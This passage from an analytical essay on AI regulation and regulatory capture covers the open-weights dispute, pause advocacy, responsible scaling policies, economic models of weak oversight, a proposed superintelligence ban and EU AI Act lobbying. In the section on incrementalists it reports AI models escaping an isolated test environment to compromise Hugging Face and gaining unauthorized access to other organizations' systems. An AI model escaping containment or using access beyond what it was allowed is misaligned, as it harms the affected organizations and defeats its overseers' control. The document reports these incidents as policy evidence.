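This is Anthropic's own account. If it is accurate, Anthropic did help to shape the law, as it was accused of doing, but a firm that wanted to raise start-ups' costs would have fought the exemption. The exemption did little to disadvantage Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year, because a company earning a few million is not much of a rival. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic would accept a disadvantage against a competitor of its own size, but it does count against Sacks's specific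 charge, which was about start-ups.

The charge of fear-mongering is harder to assess. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times analysis of what Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had published that year. Words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 in every 1,000 for Anthropic and 0.6 for OpenAI. The US government had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and critics said the company's own warnings had helped cause the ban. If Anthropic meant the warnings to win it protection from competitors, the plan was going badly. But companies do misjudge their interests, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's motive was pure.

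Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces a July 2026 dispute over open-weight models to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. As the Trump administration considered action against open models, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Meta and Mozilla were among the first signatories. Google and OpenAI signed within days, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

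If the large closed developers all wanted to shut out open models, they could have kept quiet and let the government act. Instead, two of the three best known publicly opposed restrictions. Signing is easy and doesn't show what a company's lobbyists ask for in private, but the claim that closed incumbents act together to suppress open weights now needs better evidence than Altman's testimony from three years earlier.

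Amodei gave his reasons in a post for Anthropic on July 27. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, finds this position ambiguous, because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If such models must pass a test they are bound to fail, the requirement would in effect ban the best ones. Anthropic says that this should depend on the test results, and that new training methods, some of which it helped develop, may make open models safer.

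### How much danger open weights add

Whether such a test would be good policy depends on marginal risk, which is the harm that an open release adds to what people could do already:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it does not

Both camps can accept that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm over what was attainable without it, as Anderljung and colleagues themselves write. If a library book explains how to make a certain weapon, a model that repeats the explanation adds little risk.

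The second term is open to dispute because people can describe the world without the release very differently. Advocates of open weights include closed models in the comparison, and closed models also fail. The signatories of the Nvidia letter note that attackers can breach or misuse them in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They could also argue that if anyone can download Kimi K3, stopping an American company from publishing a similar model prevents little harm and mostly removes a competitor. Amodei accepts much of this in Anthropic's post, writing that testing would have to be global to be effective and that China might agree to it for biological weapons out of self-interest. Without such an agreement, a testing rule could burden American open-weight developers while criminals used a foreign model.

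Comparing a new model with what is already available can also hide a steady increase in risk. Suppose that ten successive open models each raise the yearly chance of a major attack by 0.2 percentage points (an invented figure). A regulator who compares each model with the one before will find negligible marginal risk each time and approve all ten, although together they raise the yearly chance by 2 points. The regulator's mistake is to apply the definition of marginal risk to each release separately, when the important decision is whether to allow the whole series.

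The two sides also disagree about whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. The Nvidia letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many independent teams will find and fix more vulnerabilities than a few companies can. This is plausible for software, where a defender can often repair a flaw within days. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei replies that biology may be different. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. If that is right, an open model that is excellent at programming but useless in virology should face lighter rules than one that is good at both.

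On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues for waiting to restrict open models, without assuming that open weights are safe. He doubts that they can last, but he expects warning signs before any catastrophe. He predicts that criminals will do expensive damage by hacking and that governments will then act quickly. Bioterrorism worries him more, but most past attempts killed nobody, and AI should make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He concedes that attempts are rare and AI progress is fast, so the dangerous stage might arrive before anyone has tried an attack at the milder one. Another weakness is that a government that bans open models after the first attack cannot recall the ones people have already downloaded, so waiting is safe only if those models are not yet good enough to cause the catastrophe.

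### When an unequal burden is justified

If the marginal risk of an open model really is large, the fact that a safety rule falls hardest on its developer is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong. Anderljung and colleagues compare frontier AI with dangerous pathogens. American law requires most people who hold certain biological agents to register, undergo security assessments and accept inspections. A small university laboratory probably finds this harder than a large drug company does, but few would conclude from this alone that the drug companies wrote the rules. The laboratory has to comply because the pathogen could escape. Similarly, published weights cannot be recalled, which is why open-weight developers struggle with some duties and also why a dangerous open model would be worse than a dangerous closed one.

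It matters whether a rule targets the danger or openness itself. A duty to be able to shut down every copy excludes all open-weight models above the threshold, including harmless ones, while a duty to test a model before release, with its safeguards removed, excludes only those that prove dangerous. If a closed developer lobbied for the shutdown duty when testing would have dealt with the same risk, that would be fairly good evidence of barrier-raising capture. Alexander reports that most AI safety organizations have stayed neutral on open weights, and that the few whose proposals would rule them out describe this as collateral damage. That is a reason to look for narrower rules, but it isn't evidence of a deliberate effort to protect incumbents.

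### The critics' own interests

The critics who warn of regulatory capture have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of organizations run their own models, and Dell sells those organizations servers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that build on cheap models, and Hugging Face hosts the models. Meta has published weights that compete with what OpenAI and Anthropic sell. In the letter that all six signed, they also ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which is close to the subsidy at the top of Stigler's list. Sacks, a venture capitalist, held a White House post when he made his accusation, so investors in start-ups had at least as much access to policymakers in 2025 as Anthropic did. Industry influence on government deserves the same suspicion whether it leads to strict rules or light ones.

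Not every advocate of openness is simply defending a company's interests. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, criticizes OpenAI and Meta for recent moves away from open release, and warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect or change the services they depend on.

A speaker's obvious interest in a conclusion doesn't refute the argument for it. Anyone can check whether published weights are recoverable or whether a bill exempts small firms, and the answer is the same whoever raised the point. Interest matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. If a company would say that its rivals' models are dangerous whether or not they were, its statement isn't evidence either way. People often treat a self-interested claim as evidence of the opposite, which is a mistake because self-interested people are sometimes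 right.

Both sides have made admissions against their own interest, which deserve more weight than their other claims. The companies behind the Nvidia letter concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, concedes that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing to stop criminals and would shield American AI companies from competition.

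## The pause case: weak rules that legitimise continued development

Open-source advocates worry that the law will let only a few companies build powerful models, while pause advocates think that nobody should build models more powerful than today's for now. Pause advocates expect superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, to end in disaster unless governments stop its development.

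Their organizations overlap. PauseAI is a protest movement, ControlAI lobbies legislators, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research group that favors an internationally coordinated halt. *The Compendium*, by Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, collects the main arguments about the race to build human-level AI and how to avoid a catastrophe. Co-author Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, and co-author Gabriel Alfour designed its current lobbying campaign.

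ControlAI started in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI's supporters held protests that month, and Campaign for AI Safety (2023) advertised another at the summit. ControlAI campaigned against the voluntary safety policies that the leading developers were promoting. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that these policies looked cautious but would give developers "freedom to scale up the power of their AI models without limits or guardrails".

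Nate Soares of MIRI was milder, writing in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* that of the policies companies published for the summit, "none are close to adequate, but some are importantly better than others". An inadequate policy can still be better than nothing, but ControlAI thought a government endorsement would do harm. The summit's communiqué did not endorse the policies. ControlAI counts this among its achievements, though the governments might not have endorsed them anyway.

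The movement has since turned to legislators. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, complains that most AI policy organizations worry too much about seeming respectable, when most politicians have never heard of the risk of extinction. He wants these organizations to make sure their members mention this risk, and would consider "practical compromises" only once every politician knows about it.

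### Four complaints about weak rules

Pause advocates make several complaints about weak rules, and each needs different evidence.

One objection to a weak law is that it uses up the political chance for a strong one. Legislatures have little time, and a politician who has just voted for an AI safety law can tell worried voters that the problem is being dealt with. Pause advocates think the lost opportunity is large. According to Campaign for AI Safety, 60 percent of respondents in a British poll by ControlAI and YouGov supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so, and the figure doesn't show that any parliament was close to passing a ban.

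Developers also define the thresholds they must meet. California's SB 53, for example, lets each large developer write the safety framework that binds it. This is the easiest complaint to check, because the documents are public.

A more personal complaint about safety organizations is that people who depend on developers for jobs, funding or access may lose the will to oppose them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* imagines oil companies and environmental activists as one happy community that goes to the same parties, and suggests that AI safety works this way. But closeness doesn't silence everyone. In September 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They were a few individuals rather than organizations,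 but they had more to lose than most advocates do.

Compliance can make a dangerous activity look safe. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in November 2026, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project replied that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They feared that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly argues that regulators want AI tests to work like crash tests for cars, but a model's score on a safety benchmark doesn't indicate how it will behave after release.

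A law whose thresholds suit the developers may be useless, but that alone doesn't make it worse than no law. It does harm only if it leads legislators to drop a stronger bill, advocates to go quiet, or the public to stop worrying. The pause case therefore needs evidence of such a reaction as well as evidence that the law is weak.

### Responsible scaling policies as a test

Voluntary company policies are a useful test because they predate most of the laws and have a longer record. ARC Evals' *Responsible scaling practices* originally defined a responsible scaling policy as one that states what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up models until those protections improve. ARC Evals, a model-testing group that later became METR, had consulted with several parties on such policies.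 Anthropic's version divided models into four "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the safety levels used in biology laboratories.

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, posted by the French researcher Simeon Campos as simeon_c (2023), argued that these policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and gave an overly optimistic picture. Campos thought they allowed companies to oversell while underdelivering, and he expected them to do more harm than good by default. He also found the name misleading, and suggested that "catastrophic scaling" might be more accurate if a company cannot rule out a 1 percent risk of extinction at a given safety level. He thought much of the underlying work was useful, and proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and building on established risk management instead.

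Paul Christiano, who helped develop the idea, answered some of this in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought that even an early policy like Anthropic's reduced risk, because it made protective measures urgent and made a pause more likely if the company couldn't implement them quickly enough. But he did not consider voluntary policies a substitute for regulation. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher who had joined Anthropic, welcomed pause advocacy but complained that it lacked a coherent policy. He thought a good scaling policy was concrete and a necessary first step.

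The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Campos wanted the policies to state openly that they were voluntary, and Christiano agreed that voluntary promises were not enough. They disagreed mainly about how others would react. Campos expected governments to mistake the policies for adequate protection, while Christiano expected them to make a future pause easier.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a position between them. In *On the UK Summit* he called the publication of the companies' policies an excellent development, since outsiders could now compare them and press for improvements or government action. But in *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* he judged that no company had come close to a responsible policy on which models to train. At best, he thought, Anthropic had the beginnings of a policy for releasing models that were safe to build, which would apply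 too late to a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that a company that stops alone may fall behind others that take less care. In November, in a post that Common Dreams quotes, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

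The change supports Campos on an important point, because a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge for that situation. SB 53, which was already in force, does not prevent this kind of withdrawal, because a developer may revise its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

The episode is weaker evidence that the policy did harm. Journalists could report the retreat because the original promise was public, which is the benefit Mowshowitz described. Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is the company's own account, and the delay was short, but a developer did apparently slow down without a binding pledge. To show that the policy made things worse, a critic would have to find a government that held back from regulating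 because of it.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, try to explain how safety work could have that effect. They compare it to backburning, in which firefighters do a controlled burn on a strip of land so that a wildfire has no fuel there. Similarly, a company that adopts its own mild rules early can leave less room for rules imposed from outside.

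Yew and Judge describe a circular argument about model testing. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so voluntary promises tied to those tests look like adequate protection. When a legislature proposes binding rules, the companies reply that the science of testing is too young to write into law. Yew and Judge quote both OpenAI and Anthropic calling the science "nascent" in policy submissions. The obvious remedy is more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific.

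If tests are too immature for a statute, they seem too immature to justify training the next model. The companies could answer that they can correct a bad test in their own policies within weeks, whereas a legislature may need years. That is a fair argument against putting a particular test in a statute, but not a good one against having any law, because a legislature could set the goal and let an agency update the tests.

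Government testing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yew and Judge note that the UK's AI Security Institute often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them. The public then learns that the government has tested a model but not what it found. Yew and Judge also compare company-supported testing with credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

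Yew and Judge's argument is about how companies can use safety work, which may still be valuable. They don't claim that safety techniques fail to protect anyone, and they don't identify a law that failed because of these techniques. Their argument also applies to companies on the other side of the open-source debate. Yew and Judge describe how developers present openness as good for innovation and then ask for exemptions from the law on that basis.

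### Can poor oversight be worse than none?

An ineffective regulator might be the worst arrangement of all. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines part of this idea mathematically. It starts from a proposal in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), under which governments would set safety targets and AI companies would have to hire private regulators to show that they meet them. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time, so the proposal comes partly from the industry.

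In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. In the main example, this costs the regulator 1 unit and gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a regulator that doesn't invest catches none. AI companies race each other for a large prize. Skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60 percent risk of disaster. If the regulator catches a company doing this, it slows the company to half the safe speed. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to take precautions.

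If the government pays a regulator 1.2 units for every unsafe company it catches, the regulator has a reason not to invest in good testing. When it does invest, the companies it oversees start taking precautions, so it catches nobody and loses 1 unit. A regulator that doesn't invest breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies go back to skipping precautions, just as they would with no regulators at all. The public is left with "a false impression of safety".

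The government can do better by paying every regulator in advance and taking the money back from those that miss an unsafe company. Against companies that adapt to their regulator, investing now earns 0.2 units and not investing earns nothing. In general, good testing pays if

g > c / (1 − p²)

where g is the government's payment, c is the extra cost of good testing, and p is the chance that a careless regulator catches an unsafe company anyway. Here c is 1 and p is 0, so any payment above 1 unit is enough in principle. In the simulations, many regulators then invest, though not all.

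Bova and colleagues' model shows that badly paid regulators can be useless, but pause advocates need to show that captured regulation can be worse than none. Bova and colleagues suggest that it may be, because it can act as a "smokescreen" that discourages decision makers from acting when it matters most, but they state that they don't model this. In their model, regulators and companies cannot collude, and there is no legislature or public to deceive.

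It also assumes that the government eventually finds out what a regulator missed. If Westover and Sheffield are right that nobody can reliably judge a model's dangers, the government couldn't tell which payments to take back, and the better scheme would fail too. Illinois's audit law has a related problem. It bans pay that depends on the findings, which removes one temptation, but in the model a flat fee gives a regulator no reason to invest in better testing. Bova and colleagues also expect companies that choose their own regulators to pay more to those who will judge them favorably.

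In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) derive a case in which a weak rule makes products less safe. One company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a second adapts it for a particular use. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from a safer product. The following numbers are invented but fit the equations in the paper's simplest model.

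Suppose one company develops a model and another adapts it into a product. Each receives 1 unit of revenue for every unit of safety in the final product, and pays the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose the government requires the adapting company to bring the product's safety to 0.9. The developer no longer needs to add any, because the adapting company must reach 0.9 regardless and still makes a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, while safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

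This happens only when the weak rule applies to the adapting company alone. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. The state laws on frontier AI apply to the developers of the general-purpose models, so the result is a weak argument against them. It is a better argument against Jeremy Howard's proposal to regulate the use of AI but not its development.

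Neither model covers the effect of a weak law on later politics, but simple arithmetic shows what the pause case requires. Let S be the harm that a strong law would prevent and W the harm that a weak one would prevent. Suppose a strong law would replace the weak one if it passed. The chance of getting a strong law is q₀ if the legislature passes nothing now and q₁ if it passes the weak law. Passing the weak law does more harm than good if

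q₀ × S > q₁ × S + (1 − q₁) × W

For example, suppose the strong law would prevent ten times as much harm as the weak one and has a 30 percent chance of passing if the weak law does not pass. The weak law backfires only if it cuts that chance to below about 22 percent. For someone who thinks the weak law is worthless (W = 0), any reduction in that chance makes it backfire. But if the weak law makes the strong one more likely, passing it cannot do net harm on these assumptions. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether q₁ is lower or higher than q₀.

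### The incrementalists' reply

Supporters of gradual regulation think it is higher. They argue partly that officials who spend a few years reading safety frameworks and incident reports learn what to ask for and which answers are evasive. A government would also need such officials to enforce a halt, because someone has to recognize a forbidden training run.

They also value reporting, because legislators respond more to documented incidents than to forecasts. Pause advocates have benefited from this too. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, his office justified it with incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged that summer, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised Hugging Face, and Anthropic models had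 gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. A legal duty to report serious incidents makes disclosure less dependent on a company's willingness to admit them.

A weak law also sets a useful precedent. Once a legislature has accepted that it may regulate how companies develop models, opponents of the next bill can't easily argue that the government has no role. Other states can also reuse the definitions and add to them, as Illinois did with its annual audits. If a disaster follows, lawmakers can amend a statute that already identifies the companies and gives an office responsibility for them, which should be quicker than starting from nothing. A weak law may also prevent some harm in the meantime, while a halt isn't available.

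There are historical examples on both sides. Congress strengthened the 1938 drug law in 1962, even though the industry had fought the original. The airline industry wanted the law it got in 1938, which protected incumbents until Congress dismantled the system. A first law may therefore be more likely to grow stronger when the industry did not ask for it.

Pause advocates reasonably object that 24 years, as in the drug example, is too long. Drug disasters killed people, but on a small enough scale that the country could learn from them. If superintelligence is a few years away and its first serious failure could be final, there may be no time to amend the rules. The incrementalist case therefore depends on warning incidents bad enough to move legislators but mild enough to survive. The incidents of 2026 arguably fit that description, but the next ones may not.

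### What record would settle the question

Statements by opponents of stronger bills in hearings, veto messages and letters would be more informative than a count of later laws. A state whose legislators worry about AI will tend to pass both a first law and a second one, so the first may not have led to the second. If opponents regularly argue that the existing law is sufficient, and undecided legislators repeat the argument before voting no, the pause advocates are right about the lost opportunity. If sponsors instead build their bills on information that companies had to report under an earlier law, the incrementalists are right.

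After a serious incident, incrementalists should expect places that already have a law to tighten it faster than similar places without one write their own. If repeated public incidents led to no amendments, that would count heavily against the incrementalist view. Testing the complaint that weak rules create a false appearance of safety requires evidence from inside the companies, such as whether a developer has delayed or withheld a model because its framework required it. If no framework ever leads to such a decision while models keep becoming more capable, the frameworks probably serve only to make companies look safe.

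Researchers could test the claim that safety organizations lose the will to oppose developers by checking records of what those organizations do. If an organization helped pass a disclosure law and then campaigns for a stricter one over its former partners' objections, it has kept its independence.

The pause groups' own approach deserves the same scrutiny. In the comments on Alfour's post, a defender cited *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, which reports briefings for more than 150 British representatives and two debates in the House of Lords. A critic replied that 35 members of parliament signing ControlAI's statement was not good evidence of success. Briefings and signatures, like a company's published framework, are at best early signs of progress.

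### Would a ban escape capture?

The most prominent US alternative is the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced on September 23, 2026. Sanders gave capture as one of his reasons, saying "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, 2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI development. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules and procedures for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The United States would also seek international agreements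 to stop other countries from building superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times, after the pause advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, but the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

A ban does remove some opportunities for influence. Developers don't get to write a framework for an illegal activity, and a severe penalty is harder to absorb as a business expense than a fine. A clear prohibition also requires fewer judgments from an agency than a duty to manage risk "appropriately".

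This ban isn't entirely clear, though. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that can easily be modified to do so. Their definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Someone would have to decide what counts as a broad range and which tests to use. Companies would spend heavily to influence that decision because their survival would be at stake, and they employ many of the people best qualified to advise on it. The bill provides for an independent expert board, but this would help only if its members were in fact independent of the companies.

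The temporary pause leaves the agency even more discretion, because it ends when the agency's rules are ready. Developers could lobby for early and lenient rules, which is the usual form of rule-weakening capture. The approval system that follows is a form of licensing, so the bill could also produce the problem that open-source advocates fear. The pause's effect on competition would depend on which models it covered. If the government stopped development only of models more powerful than today's best, smaller companies could catch up with the leaders. If it also stopped development of slightly less powerful models, the leaders could keep selling their existing models while competitors were barred from matching them.

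A ban also has to get through Congress, where the companies that want to weaken modest laws have even more reason to defeat a drastic one. Pause advocates can reply that they need to win that fight only once, whereas incremental regulation gives the industry a new chance to intervene with every rule. But they would have to defend the ban for as long as the technology remained profitable, and each new Congress could repeal it or add an exemption for national security.

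## Lobbying records from the EU rules for general-purpose AI models

The lobbying over the EU AI Act is unusually well documented. Journalists and campaigners used freedom of information requests to obtain letters, proposed amendments and minutes of meetings with companies. Much of this material comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which both campaign to restrict corporate lobbying. The documents are good evidence of what companies asked for, but the groups' conclusions about what the companies achieved need more caution because of that aim.

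Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission proposes a text. The Parliament, whose members are called MEPs, and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt their own version. All three then settle their differences in closed meetings known as trilogues.

### A proposal that left general-purpose models out

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI according to its use. Systems for purposes such as hiring, education or policing counted as high-risk and had to pass a "conformity assessment" before sale. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission said it had not defined them because "only high-risk use is regulated". The proposal came a year and a half before ChatGPT, so the gap may simply reflect how officials thought about AI at the time.

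Governments began to fill the gap that November. In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed that developers of general-purpose systems carry out their own conformity assessments, under milder rules than those for high-risk systems.

The large American companies objected to the rules for general-purpose systems and wanted the duties to fall mainly on whoever adapts a model for a high-risk use. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which then held the Council presidency, that the Act needed no section on such systems. In September the US government sent a paper with similar objections.

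They had a reasonable argument. A company can test whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly, but the developer of a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort job applications or write poems. But the developer knows how it trained the model, and the customer usually doesn't.

Moving the duties to customers would also have moved the cost to many smaller firms. According to Schyns, the head of the European Digital SME Alliance said large technology companies had asked some of its members to sign a letter against the proposals. The Alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms. Another group, Allied for Startups, signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, though it says it forms its positions with its member associations.

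The companies had asked for no rules, but in December 2022 the Council settled on a compromise that would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The requirements would not take effect until the Commission had decided how to adapt them, at least a year and a half later.

### OpenAI's paper and the Parliament's version

OpenAI sent a seven-page paper to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. TIME published it the following June alongside Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. It also worried that the draft rules would treat all its general-purpose systems as high-risk by default.

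OpenAI also made narrower requests, including dropping an amendment that would classify a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check. It also asked that developers be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment, which could well benefit the public.

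The version the Parliament approved on June 14, 2023 did not contain the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It also exempted systems that only help people make decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said this exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

But the Parliament had also added duties. In March, the two MEPs leading work on the bill had proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counts 67 lobby meetings with MEPs on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year. By June the Parliament had replaced this proposal with a new category, "foundation models". Their developers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary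 of their copyrighted training data. Stanford researchers found that most developers did not yet meet the proposed requirements, so the Parliament's text went beyond existing practice.

Whether lobbying had weakened the bill by this point depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The June text was milder than the March proposal but much stricter than the Commission's original, which imposed no obligations on these developers.

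Perrigo contrasts OpenAI's paper with its public calls for regulation. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. That same month he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a threat he soon withdrew. These positions do not clearly conflict, because a company can want licenses for the most powerful systems and still object to a high-risk label for all general-purpose systems. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and had supported the new category for foundation models.

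Leufer made a better criticism. OpenAI described its safety measures at length and suggested that these measures should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. If they worked and OpenAI already used them, it could have proposed making them a legal minimum.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the final law

During the trilogues in the second half of 2023, companies sent national governments suggested wording. Meta's 134-page document had four columns. Three contained the institutions' versions, and the fourth, where negotiators would normally write what they had agreed, contained Meta's own text. Google and Microsoft wanted to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training data, and Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts.

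In October the negotiators were considering a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models, with checks by outside auditors. Google asked them to reject the tier, while Microsoft argued that the rules should cover only the most capable models. Microsoft's position is hard to explain as an attempt to raise barriers to competitors, since it would have freed smaller rivals from the rules but not Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

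European start-ups may have had more influence than either company. Mistral AI, a French developer founded in spring 2023, met the head of the responsible Commission department just over two months later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, he said that "we need more regulation". A year later he argued that the proposed rules would in effect ban European language models, and he helped start an open letter against the rules that 150 European companies signed.

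Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. His financial interest could explain why he changed his mind, but so could the arrival of a French company that might compete with OpenAI.

In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including some with Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Lobby papers that LobbyControl obtained show that the company wanted the EU to regulate applications of AI but not the models. The German government adopted the same position.

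In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy published a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, says the governments acted under pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. It objects that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed their codes, and that companies that broke them would face no penalty.

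Some of the founders said they had influenced governments. Stanislas Polu of the French start-up Dust attended a dinner with President Macron, as did Mistral. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen an announcement "based on that the next week". Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, credited "a lot of work" with improving the Act near the end. These remarks are more direct evidence of influence than counts of meetings, although founders have reasons to exaggerate their own importance.

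Corporate Europe Observatory also raises the possibility that Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. In February 2024, two months after the negotiations ended, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to look into it. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that American companies had lobbied less toward the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". But the two companies wanted similar things, so they could have behaved this way without any agreement. Mistral was also a better advocate because, unlike Microsoft, it could argue for European technological independence.

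After 36 hours of negotiation in December 2023, the three institutions agreed on two tiers of rules. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires all providers of general-purpose models to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, must also assess and reduce that risk.

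*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold, and it can also add models trained with less compute to the tier. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission estimated that training a model above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory believed that GPT-4 was the only system above it.

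Below the threshold, developers that publish their models' weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Kalley Huang, a reporter at The Information, writes that the EU loosened the rules after pushback from countries including France, Germany and Italy. Corporate Europe Observatory calls the result a major victory for the largest companies, because negotiators deleted most of the binding duties the Parliament had proposed, such as fundamental rights checks. But the final duties are legally binding, whereas the three governments had wanted self-regulation. The training summary also survived, although Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed a similar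 requirement.

### What the counts of meetings measure

Corporate Europe Observatory's best-known figures cover meetings on AI in 2023. High-level Commission officials held 84 of their 97 meetings (86 percent) with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics or research institutes. MEPs held 185 of their 277 meetings (66 percent) with companies and trade associations.

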